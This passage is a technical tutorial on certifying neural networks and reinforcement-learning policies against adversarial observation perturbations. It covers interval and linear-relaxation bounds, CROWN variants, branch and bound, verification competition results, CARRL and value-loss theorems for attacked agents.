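Sampled gradients can still show that an upper bound is probably very loose. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a small classifier on points in a square. The largest gradient norm was 136 at the training points and 144 across a dense sample of a million points in the square, while the product bound was 389. They say the two sampled values were close because the function was steepest along the boundaries between classes, where there were also training points.

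For ResNet50, a large image classifier, the gap between the sampled estimate and the product bound reached about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh used the smaller ResNet18 to check whether their sampling had missed steep regions. They blended the 1,000 images with the largest gradient norms into a million new inputs and measured the gradients again. The norms increased by less than a factor of two, which suggests that most of the gap comes from looseness in the upper bound, at least for inputs that resemble the data.

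Both estimates also grow during training. In a network with 256 hidden units per layer, the sampled estimate grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. In a wider network, with 65,536 units per layer, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold, respectively. A bound computed from the initial weights therefore gives little information about the trained policy.

Khromov and Singh studied how networks behave on and around their data, and they consider the sampled value more informative for that purpose. An observation attack is a harder case because the attacker can choose observations that the agent never saw in training. Gradients at the states an agent has visited reveal some of its weaknesses, but they cannot rule out a steeper region elsewhere in the ball.

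## Bounding the output over one input region

To certify one decision, we only need to bound the network's outputs over the perturbations of one observation allowed by a budget ε. As with ECLipsE-Gen-Local, this bound can be much tighter than a global one because many hidden units cannot switch on or off within such a small region.

For the absolute-value network from the previous section, f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), an observation of x = 0.2 with ε = 0.1 gives inputs between 0.1 and 0.3. Over this region the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so the network computes x and its output also lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The product bound of 2 allows a wider range, from 0 to 0.4, because it does not depend on which units are on.

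The examples below use the harder case ε = 0.5. The input then lies between −0.3 and 0.7, both units can switch between active and inactive, and the true output range is [0, 0.7].

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method passes a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, layer by layer. If μ holds the centres of the intervals entering a linear layer and r holds their radii, the layer's outputs have centres and radii

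μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation, such as ReLU or tanh, then acts on the two limits directly. The whole computation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, according to Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

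In the example, the inputs to the two ReLUs lie in [−0.3, 0.7] and [−0.7, 0.3]. Their outputs lie in [0, 0.7] and [0, 0.3], so the sum lies in [0, 1.0]. The upper limit is too high because it adds the two units' maximums, which no single input produces together, since the first occurs at x = 0.7 and the second at x = −0.3.

Intervals record the range of each unit but not how the units vary together, so they can be loose even when no unit can switch between active and inactive. For x between 0 and 1, the network relu(x + 1) − relu(x + 2) always outputs −1, while intervals give [−2, 0].

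Without the activations, the radii would grow by |W_K|…|W₁|, which is the absolute-matrix bound of the previous section. ReLU cannot widen an interval, so for an ℓ∞ budget the interval result is never wider than that bound. The intervals can still widen quickly with depth. In a layer of 64 units with independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/64, the absolute weights in a row sum to about 6.4 on average, so each such layer widens the intervals about sixfold before its ReLUs narrow them. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds are often loose for ordinary networks but become much tighter when the training loss includes them.

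### Two lines around an undecided unit

Linear relaxation keeps each unit's dependence on the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced a version for ReLU networks called Fast-Lin. Let z be the input to a ReLU, and let l and u be its lower and upper limits over the region. There are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the unit is active and relu(z) = z.
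- If u ≤ 0, the unit is inactive and relu(z) = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the unit is undecided.

Only undecided units need an approximation. Fast-Lin encloses each one between two parallel lines:

d·z ≤ relu(z) ≤ d·(z − l), where d = u/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's graph over the interval, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. In the example, d is 0.7 for the first unit and 0.3 for the second:

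0.7x ≤ relu(x) ≤ 0.7x + 0.21

−0.3x ≤ relu(−x) ≤ −0.3x + 0.21

Adding the two gives 0.4x ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.4x + 0.42. For x between −0.3 and 0.7, the upper line reaches at most 0.7, which is the true maximum. The lower line falls to −0.12, although the true minimum is 0.

### Substituting back to the input

In a deeper network, we make the same replacement at every hidden layer, working backwards from the output. Suppose we want a lower limit on one output, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer plus a bias. We replace each unit with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative, because a larger value of a negatively weighted unit lowers the output. The result is a linear function of the inputs to that layer's ReLUs. Those inputs are weighted sums of the units one layer earlier, so we substitute those sums and repeat the process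 until only x remains.

With parallel lines, the calculation has a compact form. Let D_k be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer k, a 0 for each inactive unit and d for each undecided one. For a network with K weight matrices, start with A_{K−1} = W_K D_{K−1} and compute

A_{k−1} = A_k W_k D_{k−1}, with D₀ = I

The lower linear function is then

f(x) ≥ A₀x + b_K + Σ A_k(b_k − h_k), summed over k = 1, …, K − 1

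Here h_k contains l for each undecided unit whose entry in A_k is negative, and 0 for every other unit. These entries supply the constant term of the upper line. A network with several outputs needs a separate h_k for each output.

It remains to minimize a linear function a·x + c over the ball around the observation x₀. For an ℓp ball of radius ε, the minimum is

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

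The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual is also ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ budget, the dual is the ℓ1 norm. The worst perturbation then shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which lowers the output by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Certifying an image policy against an ℓ∞ budget therefore doesn't require the 84-fold conversion to an ℓ2 radius. Everett and colleagues allow a different limit ε_i for each coordinate by replacing ε‖a‖_q with the ℓq norm of the vector with entries ε_i a_i. In the running example, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.12, as before.

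The lines depend on l and u, so we have to find those first. For the first layer, l and u follow directly from the input ball. For each later layer, we treat every unit as an output and run the backward substitution from it. With m layers of n units, the total work grows as m²n³, far more than interval bounds require. If no unit is undecided, the final bound is exact.

Changing ε changes the bounds, which changes the slopes of the lines, so no simple formula gives the largest ε at which a classifier's decision is provably safe. The usual solution is a binary search. For each trial ε, we compute a lower bound on the difference between the two class scores and check whether it is positive.

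### Choosing the slopes

The lower line need not be parallel to the upper one, because any line a·z with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the line and ReLU. On two classifiers with four and seven layers, the distances certified with this rule were 19–26% larger than those certified with Fast-Lin.

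However, the rule is applied to each unit separately, and in the running example it makes the bound worse. The first unit gets the lower line x and the second gets 0, so the lower limit on the output is −0.3. With slopes a₁ and a₂, the sum of the two lower lines is (a₁ − a₂)x, so any equal slopes give the exact limit of 0.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 0.7 |
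| Layer-wise (product) bound | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Exact global Lipschitz constant | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Interval bound propagation | 0 | 1.0 |
| Relaxation, parallel lines | −0.12 | 0.7 |
| Relaxation, CROWN's slope rule | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Relaxation, best slopes | 0 | 0.7 |

Linear relaxation is therefore not always tighter than interval bounds. Both methods give valid bounds, so we can keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. In this example, that gives the exact range even when the relaxation uses parallel lines.

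A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the ascent stops early, though it may be looser.

CROWN also handles tanh, which curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If a unit's input interval is entirely positive, the straight line between the ends of the curve is a lower bound, and any tangent is an upper bound. For an entirely negative interval, the straight line is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. If the interval contains 0, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point on the positive side, which a binary search can find. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve on the negative side. The auto_LiRPA library extends the method to general networks, including recurrent ones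 and transformers.

### How the error grows

At z = 0, ReLU outputs 0, while the upper line equals −ul/(u − l). For an interval from −w to w, this gap is w/2. Doubling ε roughly doubles the width of the first layer's intervals, which doubles the gap at each undecided unit and makes more units undecided. These gaps widen the next layer's intervals, making still more units undecided there.

Weng and colleagues measured the effect of depth on ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits. The numbers below are average ℓ∞ distances over 100 images. The first two methods certify that no perturbation within that distance changes the decision to a randomly chosen class. The last column gives the size of the smallest perturbation an attack found that does change it to that class.

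| Network | Layer-wise bound | Fast-Lin | Exact distance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | – | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers of 20 units | – | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0026 | 0.031 | – | 0.129 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00007 | 0.022 | – | 0.148 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00001 | 0.008 | – | 0.130 |

Fast-Lin certified a distance about 12 times as large as the layer-wise bound did on two-layer networks, and several hundred times as large on networks with three or four layers. But the certified distance fell from 24% of the attack's distance with two layers to 6% with four, while the attack's distance hardly changed. Exact distances were available only for the smallest networks. The attack came within about 20% of them, so most of the gap between the certified and attack distances on those networks comes from the certificate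 being loose.

### Relaxing one unit at a time

The choice of lines explains only a small part of this gap. The tightest convex enclosure of an undecided ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and z and above by the upper line. Linear programming can use the whole triangle for every unit, while Fast-Lin uses only one lower line per unit. On the two-layer network with 20 units per layer, using the whole triangle raised the certified distance only from 0.0309 to 0.0319, while the exact distance is 0.078.

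The triangles are loose because they describe each unit separately. Consider a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

g(x, y) = relu(x + y) + relu(x − y)

For x and y between −1 and 1, the function ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) has a maximum of 2. The input to each ReLU ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are (x + y + 2)/2 and (x − y + 2)/2. Their sum is x + 2, which reaches 3. At x = 1 and y = 0, both ReLUs output 1, but each triangle relaxation allows 1.5. Better lower lines cannot help, because this bound uses only the upper lines. A tighter bound needs a constraint that links the two ReLUs.

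Even a good approximation of the safe distance is hard to compute in general. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 safe distance, where n is the number of units.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem. It picks an undecided unit and considers two cases, one where the unit's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The unit is linear in each case, so it needs no enclosure. If the bound in one case is still too loose, the method splits another unit. In the two-input example, fixing only the first unit as active still leaves an upper limit of 3. Splitting both units gives four cases, each with an upper limit of at most 2.

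Each case also has to respect its own condition. In the absolute-value network, the case x ≤ 0 leaves the function −x. Minimizing −x over the whole ball gives −0.7, at x = 0.7, which lies outside the case. β-CROWN includes the condition in the bound by means of a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since βx ≤ 0 whenever x ≤ 0,

−x ≥ −x + βx

and β = 1 gives a lower limit of 0. The case x ≥ 0 works the same way, so together the two cases give the exact range [0, 0.7]. As with the slopes, any β ≥ 0 is valid, and gradient ascent can search for a good one.

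The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimized slopes, branching and these multipliers on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that involve several units at once. In the two-input example, the constraint that the two ReLU outputs sum to at most 2 would close the gap without branching.

Given enough time, branch and bound proves or disproves a property of a ReLU network, which neither a relaxation nor an attack is guaranteed to do. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight for which PGD found no successful perturbation in 200 steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search found one within the same perturbation limit that made the classifier label the image a two. But the number of cases can double with every split, so the running time can grow exponentially.

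### The tools in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs neural network verifiers on a common set of problems with time limits. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools were converging on a design that combines linear bounds, computed on a graphics processor, with branch and bound.

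Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, a new entrant built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of how much branching contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branching. It proved 544 properties, just over a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total. The comparison overstates the effect of branching because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and had results on fewer benchmarks.

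α,β-CROWN can time out even on networks trained to be certifiable. The 2026 competition included problems drawn from six such image classifiers. When their proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 5% timed out overall and 14% timed out on the worst network. Policies for simulated robots are usually much smaller, but an episode can contain 1,000 observations, each with its own region. At 1,000 seconds per observation, certifying one episode would take more than 11 days. A single relaxation without branching is much faster. Everett and colleagues cite less than 0.2 seconds for Fast-Lin on a digit classifier.

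The software can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT. The mathematics assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, so a result very close to the boundary can depend on the hardware. The organizers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Local Lipschitz bounds

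The same limits on each unit also bound the network's slope within the region. A ReLU network's Jacobian is W_K D_{K−1} … D₁W₁, where each D_k now holds the true slopes of the units. Only the slopes of undecided units can vary over the region, between 0 and 1. ReLU has no ordinary derivative at its kink, but its Clarke gradient, a generalized derivative, includes every value from 0 to 1 there. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the Jacobian over the region.

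Fast-Lip, the companion to Fast-Lin, bounds each partial derivative separately. With one hidden layer, the derivative of output j with respect to input k is

Σ D_ii (W₂)_ji (W₁)_ik, summed over the hidden units i

Active units contribute a fixed amount to each partial derivative. Fast-Lip adds the positive weight products of the undecided units to get the upper limit and the negative ones to get the lower limit. For deeper networks, it repeats this step layer by layer. Taking the larger absolute value of the two limits for each input, and then the ℓq norm of the resulting vector, gives a Lipschitz bound for an ℓp perturbation budget.

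In the running example, the products are 1 and −1, so the derivative lies between −1 and 1, and the bound is exactly 1. For the sign-flipped block relu(x) − relu(−x), both products are 1, which gives the same local bounds as in the previous section.

Fast-Lip becomes loose with many layers because, like interval bound propagation, it passes separate ranges from layer to layer. On a seven-layer image classifier, it certified an ℓ∞ distance of 0.00008, compared with 0.00134 for Fast-Lin. On the four-layer digit classifier, it did worse than even a global bound, certifying an ℓ2 distance of 0.065, compared with 0.177 for the product of the layers' norms. But with two layers and an ℓ1 budget, it beat both Fast-Lin and a linear program.

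*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) replaces these ranges with linear relaxation. The backward pass through the Jacobian repeatedly multiplies some quantity J by the slope d of a unit. If the unit is undecided, d lies between 0 and 1, and therefore

−relu(−J) ≤ dJ ≤ relu(J)

Both limits are ReLU functions of J, so two lines can enclose them, as with an undecided unit. Backward substitution then works on the Jacobian as it does on the network. This relaxation is much tighter than the intervals that earlier work used at this step.

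## Certifying a single action

To certify a choice among discrete actions, we have to prove that no perturbation within the budget makes another action score higher than the chosen one. For continuous actions, a certificate can only bound how far the action moves.

### From margin to radius

Let L be a proven bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score network in the ℓ2 norm, and let m be the margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest score. A perturbation of size ε moves the vector of scores by at most Lε. To change the decision, it has to close a gap of at least m between two scores. The shortest way to do this is to lower the highest score by m/2 and raise the other by m/2, which moves the vector by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. The decision can't change while Lε is smaller than that, so the certified radius is

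r = m/(√2·L)

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 100, the radius is 0.5/141.4, or about 0.0035. The earlier ℓ2 radius of 0.33 for an 84 by 84 image is almost a hundred times larger, and covering it with the same L would require a margin of about 47. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because multiplying them all by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10 and leaves r unchanged.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the highest score can fall by the full Lε while another rises by the same amount. The margin can therefore shrink by up to 2Lε, so the certified radius is m/(2L). Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, apply this result to a policy network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm by construction, which gives a radius of m/2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.1 certifies a change of 0.05 in every pixel, or 12 brightness levels.

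If the bound L holds only inside a ball of radius R, the certified radius is the smaller of R and m/(√2·L).

### Bounding the difference between two scores

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the two scores move in opposite directions by equal amounts. We can often get a tighter bound by treating the difference between two scores as the output of a network. If w_a and w_b are the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the scores of actions a and b, the difference comes from the single row w_a − w_b. The norm of this row is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the matrix, and it may be much smaller. Each rival action then has its own radius, and the smallest is the certified radius.

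Linear relaxation benefits from the same step. Suppose two actions have scores 1 + 10x and 10x, where x can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The first score ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from −1 to 1. These ranges overlap, so separate bounds can't certify the first action, although it is ahead by exactly 1 at every x. A bound on the difference can. Q-values often rise and fall together, because some states are worse than others whatever the agent does. In a collision-avoidance example from Everett and colleagues, moving another agent closer lowered the Q-value of every action shown.

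Zhang and colleagues certify the action a* that a DQN agent takes in state s by computing, for every other action a, an upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over all ŝ in B(s). If all these bounds are negative, no observation in B(s) can change the action. Pong has six actions, so each decision requires five bounds.

### The action certification rate

The action certification rate is the share of actions in an episode proven unchanged by any perturbation within the budget. To compute it, we run the agent without an attack. At each step, we bound the score differences between the chosen action and every other action over the ball around the current state. The step counts as certified if the bounds prove that the chosen action scores highest throughout the ball. Zhang and colleagues average the rate over 50 episodes, and their agents' rates range from 0 to 1.

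The rate is a lower limit on the share of decisions that are actually safe. A tighter bounding method can raise it without any change to the agent, so two rates are comparable only if they come from the same method and budget.

A high rate also doesn't guarantee a high reward. The rate weights every step equally, although a single wrong action may lose the game and many others may not matter. Four of Pong's six actions have no effect, so switching between them is harmless but still counts as a change. The rate also covers only the states the agent reached without an attack. After an uncertified step, an attacker may be able to lead the agent into states where nobody has computed a bound.

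### Limiting a continuous action

For a policy that outputs the action itself, the certificate is an upper bound on the distance ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ over all ŝ in B(s). A Lipschitz constant L gives the bound Lε. If L = 2 and the ℓ2 budget is ε = 0.25, Hopper's vector of three torques changes by at most 0.5. Clipping the torques to their allowed range can't increase this distance, because clipping is 1-Lipschitz.

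Linear relaxation instead gives a lower and an upper limit for each torque. To bound the change in the whole action, we find the larger distance from each unperturbed torque to its limits, then take the square root of the sum of the squares of these distances. For example, if the three torques can move by at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the whole action can move by at most √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.

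These limits apply to the action, not its consequences. Whether a torque change of 0.3 matters depends on the robot and its current position.

### Total variation distance for Gaussian policies

A PPO policy samples its action from a probability distribution, so a perturbation changes that distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the distance is 0.1, the perturbation changes the probability of any event, such as "the first torque exceeds 0.5", by at most 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues use this distance to bound the loss of value under attack.

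Suppose that the policy adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the mean action, and that a perturbation moves the mean by a distance d. Both distributions look the same in every direction at right angles to the line between the two means, so only the position along that line matters. The event that separates them best is that the action lies closer to the original mean than to the new one. The boundary is halfway between the means, at a distance of d/2 from each. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the original policy gives this event probability Φ(d/2σ) and the perturbed policy gives it 1 − Φ(d/2σ). The total variation distance is the difference:

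TV = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 ≤ d/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.399·d/σ

The inequality holds because the slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π). If the noise has a general covariance matrix Σ, replacing σ with the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ gives a valid bound.

Theorem 6 of Zhang and colleagues gives the constant as √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, twice the correct 0.399. Their proof integrates the absolute difference between the two densities but omits the factor ½ in the definition of total variation distance. The exact expression in the proof therefore approaches 2 as the means move apart, although a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Their bound on the loss of value does include the ½, so combining the two results gives a bound on the loss that is valid but twice as large as necessary. In training, the constant only rescales a penalty whose weight they tune anyway.

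For PPO, Zhang and colleagues bound the total variation distance using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The distance is at most √(KL/2), and here KL = d²/(2σ²), so the bound is 0.5·d/σ, about 25% looser than the direct bound.

A noisier policy gets a better certificate, although the noise may reduce its reward. In the Hopper example, the ℓ2 radius is about 0.25. If the policy's mean has a Lipschitz constant of only 1 and σ = 0.1, the total variation distance is at most 0.79 by the exact formula and 0.99 by the linear bound, so neither guarantees much. With σ = 0.5, both give about 0.20. The mean can move equally far in both cases, but with more noise the action distributions before and after the move overlap more.

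For a policy without noise, such as one trained with DDPG, the total variation distance is 1 whenever the action changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a smoothed version that adds Gaussian noise to the action. The bound then applies to an agent that actually adds this noise when it acts. For a DQN, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so certifying the action means proving that the distance is 0.

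### Total variation distance for softmax policies

A policy with discrete actions can also choose at random. It usually converts its scores z into probabilities with softmax, which makes the probability πᵢ of action i proportional to exp(zᵢ). If the agent always takes the most probable action, the margin radius applies to these scores as it does to Q-values. If it samples from the probabilities instead, we need to bound how much they can change.

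Let A be any set of actions, and let p be its total probability. Raising the score of an action i inside A changes p at a rate of πᵢ(1 − p), and raising the score of an action outside A changes it at a rate of −πᵢp. The squared length of the gradient of p is therefore

(1 − p)²·Σ πᵢ² (over i in A) + p²·Σ πᵢ² (over i not in A)

A sum of squares of nonnegative numbers is at most the square of their sum, so the first sum is at most p² and the second at most (1 − p)². The gradient's length is then at most √2·p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½, where it equals √2/4. Since this holds for every set A,

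TV ≤ (√2/4)·‖z(ŝ) − z(s)‖₂ ≈ 0.354·‖z(ŝ) − z(s)‖₂

If we measure the change in scores in the ℓ∞ norm instead, the same argument gives a constant of ½. For scores that are L-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the total variation distance is at most 0.354·Lε.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* gives the constant as 1/4 for the ℓ2 norm, which is too small. With only two actions and equal scores, each action has probability 0.5. Raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the first probability to 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.5498, so the total variation distance is 0.0498. The scores have moved by 0.1·√2 = 0.1414 in the ℓ2 norm, so a constant of 1/4 gives a bound of only 0.0354. The correct constant gives 0.0500, just above the actual distance.

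With two actions, the steepest slope of the probability as a function of the score difference is 1/4. But that difference can change by up to √2 times the ℓ2 change in the scores, which accounts for the missing factor. The paper's listing shows only the original October 2025 version, with no correction. Any numerical certificate for a softmax policy that uses the paper's formula needs to be about 41% larger to be valid. The error doesn't affect the comparison between a network before and after pruning, because the same constant multiplies both bounds.

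### CARRL: choosing the action with the best worst case

A failed certificate for an image classifier can serve as a warning, but an agent must still choose an action. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using the bounds to make that choice. Their method, CARRL, adds this step to a trained DQN. The agent receives only the perturbed observation ŝ, but the true state lies within ε of it. For each action, CARRL uses Fast-Lin to compute a lower bound on Q over the ε-ball around ŝ, then takes the action with the highest bound.

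Suppose that the agent has two actions with these values:

| Action | Q at the observation | Lower limit in the ball | Upper limit in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An ordinary DQN takes action 1, which has the higher Q-value at the observation. CARRL takes action 2, because that action's Q-value is at least 0.5 wherever the true state lies.

In the extended version of the method, Everett and colleagues added a certificate of suboptimality. In the true state, the best action's Q-value can't exceed the highest upper limit, which is 0.9, while the Q-value of action 2 is at least 0.5. Action 2 is therefore at most 0.4 worse than the action the agent would have taken if it had known the true state. In general,

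Q(s, best action) − Q(s, chosen action) ≤ highest upper limit − lower limit of the chosen action

The highest upper limit is the same whichever action the agent chooses, so CARRL's rule picks the action with the strongest guarantee. Even with this guarantee, two false observations of the same state can lead CARRL to different actions, each with its own limit on the loss.

The formula can be very loose when Q-values move together. In the earlier example with scores 1 + 10x and 10x, CARRL takes the first action, which is best at every x. But the certificate subtracts that action's lower limit, 0, from the same action's upper limit, 2, so it bounds the loss at 2 when the true loss is 0. Bounding the differences between the actions' Q-values would remove this error.

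If the lower limits were exact, CARRL would depart from the DQN only where the DQN's action can change within the ball, because an action with the highest score at every point of the ball also has the highest minimum. CARRL would also never choose an action whose score at some point in the ball is below another action's minimum. When some ReLUs are undecided, Fast-Lin's limits may be looser for some actions than for others, so CARRL can choose a different action from the one it would choose with exact limits.

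The rule also works for policies that don't estimate Q-values, for which CARRL computes lower bounds on the scores that go into the softmax. Another variant subtracts a penalty for a wide range of possible Q-values, which favours actions whose value depends little on the exact state.

### A separate budget for each input

In the collision-avoidance task, only the other agent's position is uncertain. CARRL therefore gives the two coordinates of that position a positive budget and all other inputs, such as the agent's own goal, a budget of zero.

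No finite budget covers every error from a sensor with Gaussian noise. Everett and colleagues suggest a budget of twice the sensor's standard deviation, which covers about 95% of errors in a single reading. With independent readings, the chance that every error falls within its budget drops to about 91% for two readings and about 63% for ten.

### Results on three tasks

In the collision-avoidance task, the agent moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. Everett and colleagues tested the agent against another that walks straight to its own goal, with 100 trials for each of five random seeds. A larger CARRL budget led to fewer collisions under both attacks and random noise. The reward rose until the budget reached about 0.1 metres and fell sharply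 beyond about 0.2. With a budget of 2 metres, the agent ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, up to 200. The network had only two layers of four units. An attack with a budget of 0.075 cut the DQN's average reward from 200 to 105. CARRL with a budget of 0.1 brought it back to 200. Here too, much larger budgets made the reward fall steeply.

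In the Pong experiment, CARRL used enumeration instead of linear relaxation. The attacker could only move the ball down, by at most seven pixels, so CARRL moved it back up by every possible distance and ran the network on each resulting image. This gives the exact minimum for that attack in only a few runs. Enumeration would be impossible for an ordinary ℓ∞ budget, because changing each pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by at most one brightness level already allows about 3^7056 images. The reward was highest when CARRL's budget was close to the attacker's. This result supports the decision rule but gives no evidence that Fast-Lin's bounds are tight enough for image policies.

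On the smaller tasks, the bounds required little computation. On an ordinary processor, they raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds in cartpole and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds in collision avoidance. In the latter task, the tighter bounds from a full linear program led to the same action as Fast-Lin more than 99% of the time for budgets below 0.1. With larger budgets, Fast-Lin became much looser. In one example, the lowest Q-value found by dense sampling was 0.3, while the certified lower bound was 0.16.

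### The attack and the meaning of Q

The collision-avoidance and cartpole experiments measure reward under a weak attack, which takes a single gradient step towards the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. Everett and colleagues mention PGD, which takes many steps, as an alternative. The attack also assumes that the agent follows the ordinary DQN rule. An attacker who knew about CARRL would instead look for an observation at which a bad action has the highest lower bound on its Q-value. CARRL's recovery in cartpole therefore shows that it defeats an attack designed for DQN. A stronger attack might lower the reward again, although it could not invalidate the certificate of suboptimality.

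That certificate, however, concerns the network's estimate of Q. Both CARRL papers assume that training has made the network equal to Q*, the true value of taking an action and then acting optimally, but real networks only approximate it. If the error were never more than α, the true loss could exceed the certified loss by up to 2α, because the best action might be worth α more than the network estimates and the chosen action α less. The agent would still choose the same action, because subtracting α from every lower limit doesn't change their order. But nobody has a proven value of α for a typical deep Q-network. Everett and colleagues suspect that the approximation error explains part of the fall in reward at large budgets, since very cautious actions take the agent to positions that were rare in training.

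Even a perfect estimate of Q* would leave a gap between CARRL's certificate and the actual return. Q* is the expected return if the agent acts optimally from the next step on, which requires correct observations. An attacker who perturbs every observation can cause another loss at every later step. The certificate therefore limits only the damage from one false observation, as if the attack ended there.

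## From single actions to total reward

A guarantee for the total reward has to cover an attack that alters every observation, whether the attack causes many small losses or one wrong action that ruins the rest of the episode.

### The value-loss theorem

Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over every state s and every ŝ in B(s). Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues bounds the loss of value under the strongest adversary in the SA-MDP:

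V(s) − V_attacked(s) ≤ α·D for every state s, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward. The theorem motivates the penalty that Zhang and colleagues add during training, and later work on pruning uses it too.

A bound of the same order follows from the performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning. Let V and Q be the values of the policy with correct observations. In an attacked episode with states s_t and actions a_t,

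V(s₀) − V_attacked(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ(V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)) ]

Each term is the loss from taking action a_t once and then acting on correct observations. The identity holds because Q(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of the next reward plus γV(s_{t+1}). Substituting this cancels every V term except V(s₀), which leaves V(s₀) minus the discounted rewards of the attacked episode.

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would take in s, but the attacked agent draws its action from π(· | ŝ). The expected loss at one step is therefore the difference between two averages of the same function. It is at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value. Every Q-value lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so the gap is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). Adding up the discounted steps contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ):

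V(s) − V_attacked(s) ≤ 2R_max·D/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how many times the attacker can act, and the other reflects how long a wrong action's consequences can last.

At γ = 0.99, the lemma gives 20,000·R_max·D, while α is 19,802·R_max. The published constant is slightly too small. Suppose that an agent earns R_max at every step while it stays on a ledge, and −R_max at every step from the moment it steps off. With correct observations it never steps off, but the attacker can show it an observation at which it does so with probability p. Then D = p, and the loss of value is

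2R_max·p/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))]

For p = 0.00001, this is 0.1998·R_max, but α·D is only 0.1980·R_max. The error is largest at γ = 0.5, where α is 6·R_max and the smallest valid constant is 8·R_max. At γ = 0.99, the error is about 1%, too small to affect the calculations below.

### When the bound is vacuous

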